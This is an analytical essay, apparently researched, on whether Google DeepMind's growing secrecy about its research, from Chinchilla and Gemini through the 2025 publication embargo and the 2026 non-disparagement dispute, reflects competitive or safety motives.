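| Result | A lab guided by competition | A lab guided by safety |
|---|---|---|
| A better way to train models | Withholds it, at least until a product uses it | Withholds it if it would help careless labs catch up |
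| A test that a rival's model wins | Withholds it | Publishes it |
| A technique that makes any model safer | Withholds it if customers would pay for it | Publishes it |
| A dangerous ability with no commercial value | Has no reason to withhold it | Withholds it, whoever would gain from it |

The last case is plausible. TIME mentions researchers who were building an AI system to design medicines and found that it could easily design deadly chemicals instead.

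By this test, Dean's rule was competitive. Lifting a restriction when a product launches makes sense if the aim is to reach customers first. It would be strange for a safety restriction, because a method does not become safer when Google puts it in a product. AlphaFold 2 offers a small example of a safety restriction. Hassabis told Patel that DeepMind had consulted more than 30 experts, including biosecurity specialists, before sharing its protein predictions, and had made small changes to which structures it released. DeepMind had no obvious commercial reason to hold back those few structures while giving away the rest.

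Research that makes Google look bad is the most revealing case because the two motives conflict directly. Some employees told the Post they feared the new approvals could quietly stop controversial papers. They gave the example of a 2020 paper on the harms of large language models, which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell wrote with others while leading Google's Ethical AI team. A company worried mainly about safety would want other developers to read a paper like that.

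## What was shared and withheld after the merger, and how did research norms change?

The merged lab's main product was Gemini, a family of language models that also work with images, audio and video. Google DeepMind introduced it in December 2023 with a technical report, a document that a company issues about its own model, without peer review and with details of its choosing. It has since published model cards for later versions as well. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the lab wrote that it was giving "more essential information" than in earlier cards. Even so, outsiders learned much less about either model than they had about Chinchilla:

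| | Chinchilla paper (March 2022) | First Gemini report (December 2023) | Gemini 3 Pro card (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 70 billion parameters | 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion for the two smallest models, no figure for the larger ones | No figure |
| Training data | 1.4 trillion tokens, with the share from each source | Kinds of data, such as web pages, books and code, but no amounts | Kinds of data, but no amounts |
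| Training compute | About 5.9 × 10²³ operations | Types of chip, but no total | Type of chip, but no total |

The three missing figures are closely connected. In the 2023 report, the lab wrote that it had used Chinchilla's method to choose the number of training tokens for its largest models. Suppose that meant about 20 tokens for each parameter, as with Chinchilla itself. A model with N parameters would then cost roughly:

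operations ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Anyone who knew a model's size, training token count or compute could work out the other two, so a lab that wanted to hide one had to hide all three.

Google DeepMind has been a little more open about the general design. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a 2025 model card, identifies the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, which contains many subnetworks but sends each token through only a few of them. The card cites six published papers on the technique. It credits the model's improvements to "refinements in architectural design and optimization methods", which gives a rival almost nothing to copy. Some later cards add little. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers them to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card.

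However, the lab now publishes a great deal about the dangers of AI. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and testing by outside organizations. It also examines whether AI is speeding up the lab's own research, and finds no significant overall acceleration.

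OpenAI had already set the precedent for withholding technical details in March 2023, when its GPT-4 report omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method and cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Nine months later, Google DeepMind disclosed slightly more, giving the sizes of its smallest models and the types of chip it used. As with Chinchilla, these details don't show whether competition or safety was the motive, and decisions about individual papers are better evidence.

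### The embargo reported in 2025

At the start of April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy meant to protect the company's lead. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) gives the most specific rule, a six-month embargo on publishing "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people also told the newspaper that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the lab publishing Google's original transformer research today.

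DeepMind never published some papers, including, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, papers with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that put it in a bad light. The lab also reportedly blocked some work on the weaknesses of other companies' systems because it did not want to appear hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* identifies OpenAI as one of those companies. A person close to DeepMind disputed this part of the account, telling the Financial Times that the lab publishes research on security flaws after giving the affected company a chance to fix them.

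According to ITdaily, the company replied that it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. The tightening is therefore well established, but the accounts of particular blocked papers depend on unnamed staff.

The embargo fits the competitive argument better than the safety one. A method that would help a careless lab build something dangerous is usually just as useful to that lab six months later. Six months matters a great deal in a product race, since Gemini 3 Pro came out only about eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro. The embargo could still serve safety if the leading lab used the time to make its system safe, as Bostrom's argument requires, and six months is the figure in his example. But the scientists who spoke to the Financial Times described a policy for protecting Google's position.

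The embargo is also milder in one respect than Dean's 2023 rule, because it has an end date, while a paper held back until there is a product might never be published.

Withholding an unflattering comparison is even stronger evidence of a competitive motive, because a lab guided by safety would want customers and other developers to know if a rival's model was safer than its own. Blocking a paper about OpenAI's flaws is harder to explain, because a competitor would gain from publishing it and a safety-minded lab would want the flaws fixed. If the report is right, DeepMind was probably trying to avoid OpenAI publicly retaliating by publishing Gemini's flaws.

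### What stayed open

Google DeepMind continued to release weights for Gemma, a family of smaller models built for outsiders to download. Its *Model cards*, a list of documents about its models, has 15 entries for Gemma models. Gemma 4 came out in April 2026. Google DeepMind's download page for the 31-billion-parameter version, *Gemma 4 31B*, offers the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 license and links to a technical report. This version scored 89.2% on the AIME 2026 mathematics problems, against 20.8% for the largest Gemma 3 model, according to the company's *Gemma 4*. The two smallest versions can run offline on a phone.

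The lab has also disclosed training details for Gemma that it withholds for Gemini. In its Gemma 3 report of March 2025, it wrote that it had trained the 27-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens. Anyone can therefore estimate the cost:

6 × 27 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about four times Chinchilla's training compute, not counting the compute used for the larger model whose outputs Gemma 3 was trained on. Gemma 3 also used more than 500 training tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. A small lab can learn from this how far Google exceeds the Chinchilla ratio when it wants a model that takes little compute to run.

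Google's release of Gemma's weights makes it hard to argue that safety alone explains the secrecy around Gemini. A lab can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove a model's safeguards. A lab worried mainly about misuse would be at least as careful with weights as with papers. Google could reasonably answer that Gemma is less dangerous because it is less capable than the best Gemini models. But releasing Gemma also costs Google few sales and attracts developers who might otherwise use a rival's free model.

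In science, the lab has released much more. It released code and weights for GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model described in Science in November 2023, and for its successor, GenCast, a year later. AlphaFold 3, which had commercial value to Isomorphic Labs, was the exception. In September 2026, Fortune reported that the lab had published predictions for the effects of all 9 billion possible single-letter mutations in the human genome. As with the AlphaFold database, most biologists can use these predictions without running a model, though they can't examine how the model made them.

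The lab also continued to publish safety research. On 2 April 2025, a day after the Financial Times report, it posted a 145-page paper on its approach to the safety of general AI. It had earlier released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying what happens inside Gemma 2 models. Publishing this work follows from the safety argument, but it also does little to weaken a lab's competitive position, because most of it doesn't help anyone build a stronger model.

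The number of papers published would not show whether the lab shares as much as it used to. A paper delayed by six months still counts toward a yearly total, and a lab could publish hundreds of minor papers while withholding its most important ones. Zeta Alpha's ranking of the most-cited papers, in which DeepMind did well, covers 2022, the year before the merger.

### Google and its rivals

Google's competitors have also become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may be because the index added questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies disclosed the least about training data and training compute, which are also missing from the Gemini documents.

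The six companies that the index has scored every year give a fairer comparison, because newcomers can't affect their ranking. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second among the six in 2023. In 2025, Meta came last and OpenAI second to last, while AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, rose to first. Google is also one of the six, so it must have placed second, third or fourth that year, ahead of OpenAI and Meta.

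Meta's fall is a warning about Gemma. Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 models but no technical report for the main one, so outsiders could run Llama 4 without knowing how Meta had made it.

The scores also depend partly on how much a company chooses to explain. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Google among seven companies that submitted their own reports, while the index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. The index also doesn't measure how often models cause harm. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) describes a separate review of 13 providers, including Google. The review found that people know more than ever about how the public uses these models, but still don't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

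### The costs of secrecy

Withholding details most directly harms reproducibility. Facebook's researchers were able to rebuild AlphaZero from DeepMind's papers, though the work was expensive and took some guesswork. Nobody could do that with Gemini, since the documents omit even the size of the model. Other labs can test Gemini by sending it queries, but they can't tell whether good results come from a better method, more data or more chips. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that researchers everywhere would lose access to DeepMind's work. She doubted that the lab would now release something as important as AlphaFold so readily. The release of AlphaFold 3 partly supports her view, but the release of GenCast does not.

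Outsiders have a harder time checking a model's safety when its documentation comes late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw this as a violation of commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google had called the release experimental, but the public could already use it. Google published the card in mid-April and a technical report in June. In August 2025, a group of British lawmakers accused the lab of what a Fortune headline called a "breach of trust" over the delay. The lab published the model card for its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, on the day of the model's release.

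This delay is hard to defend on either argument. A safety report on a model that people are already using reveals little that a rival could copy, and safety is the reason to publish it on time. Most likely, Google was in a hurry to release the model and did not wait for the report.

One researcher told the Financial Times, as quoted by ITdaily, that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and for some it was the direct reason to leave. A scientist who spends three years on unpublished work at Google has little to show a university. A former DeepMind researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, said the company now cared more about products and less about "getting research results out for the general public good".

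People at leading labs often reply to all this by saying that the ideas get out anyway because researchers change jobs so often. In the Semafor article *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) reports hearing this repeatedly. Many researchers have certainly moved, including John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2 and left for Anthropic in 2026. Fortune (2026) argued that he was unlikely to have gone for the money and must have seen a better scientific opportunity there.

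But when an employee takes an idea to another company, only that company learns it. A university group, a government tester or a small start-up learns nothing when Jumper joins Anthropic. If the reply is correct, secrecy does little to slow Google's strongest competitors, who can afford to hire its staff, but keeps information from the people best placed to check Google's work independently. That would be bad for safety, since Bostrom's case for secrecy depended on the leader staying well ahead of its rivals.

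Hassabis told Albergotti in January 2026 that the retreat from open research was slowing AI down, as were shortages of parts such as memory chips. "It may be a good thing that it's not as fast," he said, because society has a lot to think through before general AI arrives. This differs from Bostrom's argument about a leader's advantage, because if every lab moves more slowly, governments and the public gain time even when no lab is far ahead.

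But in the same interview, he gave commercial pressure as the reason for sharing less, and called the change "a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable". Giving society extra time was at most a welcome side effect. His statement is stronger evidence of motive than the anonymous accounts, because he was speaking on the record as head of the lab and had every reason to prefer the explanation about helping society.

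### August to November 2026

Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab seven months later. On 5 August 2026 Google announced that he would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, second author of the DQN paper, took over the lab as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, some employees saw the lesser title as a sign of the lab's shrinking influence. Jeff Dean left the same day to found a start-up. At the time, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

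The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the changes further eroded DeepMind's autonomy and that some teams were moving into Google proper. One of them, the 90-person AI responsibility team, went to Google's global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team would lose independence and access to the people building the models.

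The accounts of the reshuffle don't mention any change to paper approval, though closer corporate control might lead a lab to publish less. The 2025 embargo appears to be the most recent publication rule reported.

The dispute that followed in November was about a non-disparagement clause, which restricts what staff may say about the company even if they reveal no research, whereas paper approval determines which research findings they may publish. On 3 November the Washington Post reported that employees in Britain were protesting a clause that banned them for life from publicly criticizing Google. The newspaper had seen one contract and interviewed two employees. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) traces the protest to Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October over Google's military work and decided to speak to the BBC despite the clause. Colleagues then checked their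 own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion.

Google answered that it does not apply the restriction to former employees, and it had recently removed the post-employment ban from new contracts. Staff wanted it removed from existing contracts too. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, so Google might not always be able to enforce the clause. One employee thought enforceability hardly mattered, telling the Post that the purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

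The clause may also help explain why so much of the evidence about DeepMind's publication rules comes from anonymous sources. A former scientist who publicly described Google blocking an unflattering paper would be criticizing the company, and under the older contracts Google could at least threaten to sue.
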